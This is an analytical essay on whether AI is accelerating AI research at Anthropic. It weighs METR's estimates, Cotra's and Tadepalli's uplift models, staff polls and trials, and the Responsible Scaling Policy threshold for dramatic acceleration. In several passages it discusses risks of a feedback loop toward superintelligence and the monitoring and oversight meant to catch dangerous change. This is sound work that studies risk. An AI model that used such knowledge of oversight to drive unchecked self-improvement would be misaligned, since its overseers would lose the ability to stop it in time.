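In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recounts the best-known objection to the AECI estimate, which came from Ord. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much bigger training run than earlier models did, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

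A jump in progress from one year to the next can mislead. Suppose a company gains 10 points every year from better methods and another 10 every second year from a much larger training run. Its yearly gains alternate between 10 and 20 points, averaging 15 over a long period. Anyone who compared a 10-point year with the 20-point year after it would find that progress had doubled, although nothing about the company had changed.

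METR had data that outsiders lacked. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding the unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks a single step at Mythos could explain the public models alone, but not the public and internal models together. The internal models do make that explanation harder to believe, though three models that finished training within a few months of each other are not much evidence of a new long-term trend.

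Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered Ord differently, pointing out that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a good answer for people who already trust METR's reading of the unpublished evidence. Everyone else has to rely on the published estimates, which follow.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
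|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 documentation, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | About 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3–3 would not surprise it) |

All of these are above 1, so there has probably been some acceleration on these tests. Rodriguez reports that nearly every version of METR's analysis came out at around two, but the evidence for a doubling is much weaker than the evidence for some increase.

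### What public data show

If AI were speeding up the whole industry as much as it is speeding up Anthropic, the best public models should also be improving faster, but their pace has hardly changed. On Epoch AI's index, the best public score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

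METR suggests two possible reasons why Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, so part of the recent rise was the scores catching up with those abilities. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the comparison understates its progress.

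Public scores also omit the most capable systems, including the three unreleased models, which were better than anything the public had used. But companies had unreleased models in earlier years too, so an acceleration could be missing from public data only if the gap between internal and public models has widened. That may have happened, but nobody outside the companies has the figures to check.

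AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. The study found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, driven by reasoning models. People invented reasoning models before coding agents could work alone for long. A single good idea had therefore already sped up progress across the industry, which makes it less surprising that Anthropic's pace might rise again for reasons other than AI doing research.

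Total revenue can also accelerate without a feedback loop. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, overall growth rose towards Anthropic's rate, even though neither company had sped up.

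### METR's reasons for crediting AI

METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because each gain in AI takes more work than the last and much of the progress comes from larger computers. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, it reasoned that a marked speed-up would need a remarkable increase in some other input. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

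Rodriguez distinguishes what started the acceleration from what sustained it. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. The pace changed at about the time Claude was learning to code for hours on its own. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their own areas, and one said they had found promising directions because colleagues could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

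The timing and the interviews fit METR's explanation, but they would also fit a smaller role for AI. Many things change at a fast-growing company in a year, and staff notice a tool they use every day more than a gradual increase in chips. Most of METR's case for the 80 per cent figure is redacted.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be giving researchers about a tenfold boost. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

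First, she treats the capability of a model as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Growth in capability is then the sum of growth in the two. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods must supply the whole increase. Let $s$ be the share of earlier growth that came from methods. To double total growth, progress in methods must speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

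The implied speedup in methods is a factor of 3 if methods supplied half of the earlier growth, and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the doubling of growth is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

The second step allows for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that progress in methods is proportional to

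$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With experiment compute on its old path, making progress two or three times as fast takes four or nine times the labour.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring and chip purchases used to grow just fast enough to maintain the old pace as improvements got harder. To sustain a faster pace with the same hiring, AI has to help more and more. Because the acceleration had already lasted for months, Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift is perhaps tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

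The last step has the largest effect on the result. Suppose methods used to become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the difficulty rose in proportion, both close to the published estimates. Doubling progress in methods would then take a fourfold uplift at the start, tenfold after six months and 25-fold after a year. Tripling it would take ninefold at the start and 56-fold after six months. If Anthropic's true uplift is around ten, AI has probably not been tripling progress in methods for long, unless something else has helped.

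The second step also depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If Amdahl's law applied and labour and compute had equal weights, no amount of labour could more than double the pace of progress in methods. If that is right, Anthropic must have found more compute for experiments, discovered something that made progress easier, or accelerated less than METR thinks.

Cotra's tenfold uplift means that every researcher does everything ten times faster. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would achieve much less, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

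### What staff report and what trials measure

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount.

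METR had already criticised such evidence in May, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on an earlier model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In METR's own survey, published the same month (METR, 2026), people's answers varied with what they were asked to estimate. They put the increase in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times and the increase in their speed at 3 times.

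Controlled trials have found smaller effects. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, reported by METR (2026) in February, programmers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit could be much higher, because the trial missed developers and tasks that AI might have helped most. These programmers also used much older models than Anthropic's staff did in October 2026. The trials give reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, but they can't rule out a twelvefold uplift.

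Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the uplift from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Code is only one part of research. If it counts for half and everything else stays the same, the formula from Cotra's second step gives about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa tried several standard models, and all of them gave an uplift of more than two, provided that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. That condition may not hold, because AI tends to make code easier to produce. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

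"Uplift" should mean the same thing in all these comparisons. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a clear test for a fourfold uplift. The company would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Someone who writes a script in a tenth of the usual time might report a tenfold gain even if their overall uplift is far below fourfold. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who devised the test, thought a fourfold uplift very unlikely at the time. Rodriguez reports that after METR's assessment, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong about how much progress would speed up this year.

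### The part played by experiment compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas to test would give them more chips to test them on. He uses Greenblatt's model, in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

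If AI makes researchers three times as productive and the company triples their compute, software progress triples. On a logarithmic scale, higher researcher productivity accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and extra compute for 45 per cent. If METR's 80 per cent is divided in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration, R&D compute for 36 per cent and other causes for the remaining 20 per cent.

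If experiment compute rose in step with labour, a threefold speed-up in methods would take only a threefold uplift at the start, rather than the ninefold uplift in Cotra's estimate. A company could then have doubled its pace even if its staff were far less than ten times as productive.

Tadepalli infers the increase in R&D compute from what would have made sense for Anthropic, which hasn't published the figures. Extra chips might have been too expensive, or more valuable for training and serving customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives his answer that AI would deserve 80 per cent of the credit only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt limited by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code, which is consistent with Tadepalli's account.

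How much of the acceleration AI caused depends partly on the comparison used. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra experiments, so it would have lost more than 44 per cent of the acceleration. But in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so only the part that comes from labour would remain. If Tadepalli is right about the compute, his lower share is therefore more useful for judging whether such an explosion is likely.

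### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of AI progress to keep rising, so one doubling followed by a steady pace would not qualify. The pace would also have to rise without faster growth in compute, because a company that bought chips faster and faster could speed up its progress for a while with no help from AI.

The uplift at Anthropic must keep growing just to hold the pace of progress at double, so it would have to grow even faster for progress to accelerate.

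Davidson separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's findings. He now thinks full automation of AI research will come considerably sooner than he did before, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He has become only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. To explain why, he divides the feedback loop into stages:

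$$\text{higher ECI} \rightarrow \text{more research labour} \rightarrow \text{more total research effort} \rightarrow \text{higher ECI}$$

He changed his mind most about the link from ECI to labour. A moderate rise in the scores of Anthropic's models seems to have brought a large rise in what its researchers could do.

Davidson learned less about how labour affects total effort, because he thinks the doubling rules out only the strongest views about compute bottlenecks. This reasoning assumes that labour grew faster while compute did not. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also increased its experiment compute, the past year is weaker evidence that more labour can raise total effort without more compute.

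The link from effort back to ECI corresponds to $r$, the returns to research. Davidson thinks this link is slightly stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, as when reinforcement learning began to work well. He notes that sceptics can't dismiss every link at once. If AI did little to speed up Anthropic's research, and the company did progress twice as fast, then ordinary research must have been unusually productive, which is also evidence for the loop.

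Cotra is more alarmed, and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it said it was not confident, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Even if nothing stops progress, the feedback loop may not be strong enough to speed it up. Davidson's view fits the published evidence better, because one increase in pace can't show whether the next will be larger or smaller. He adds that even without accelerating returns, full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster, which he doesn't think society could handle.

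### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for this kind of speed-up. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when overall capabilities progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez writes that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development activity.

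In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version of its risk report was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but says they might already have crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

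Cotra believes that Anthropic has already passed the threshold. METR's figures don't quite establish this, because METR compared the past year with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace, which may have been higher. But nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, and a company that waits for certainty will notice the threshold only after passing it. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, its latest IPO filing says it now has, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

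### Indicators of further acceleration

The most direct indicator would be how long each equal gain in ability takes, reported alongside compute. If each gain of ten AECI points took less time than the last while spending on chips stayed on its previous trend, the feedback loop would be getting stronger. Companies would need to include internal models and report when training finished, because release dates also depend on safety tests and commercial plans.

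Three measurements that Anthropic has begun to publish in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* would help: the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in the first measure and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The trend could easily slow as the remaining work gets harder to automate. The division of compute would test Tadepalli's explanation if Anthropic separated experiments from final training runs and published several years of figures. Oversight affects whether people would notice a dangerous change in time to stop it, though it doesn't measure the pace of development.

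Benchmarks may become less useful just when they matter most. METR notes that models are reaching the top of many of Anthropic's tests. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its score can barely rise, even if the model improves a lot. Rodriguez mentions METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster even as AI was solving famous open problems. Records of real work, like the ones Naam used, could show whether test scores understate or exaggerate progress.

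A company could measure the first link in Davidson's loop with a randomized trial. For two months, some research teams would use its newest internal model and others the previous one, with the same experiment compute, and the company would compare what they achieved. Researchers would probably accept an older model more readily than none. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether a given gain in ability was speeding up research more or less than before.

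McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where it stands on its threshold. Even if the company keeps its methods secret, it could report how fast its experiment compute has grown since October 2025. That figure would show how much of the acceleration could be due to AI rather than to more compute.
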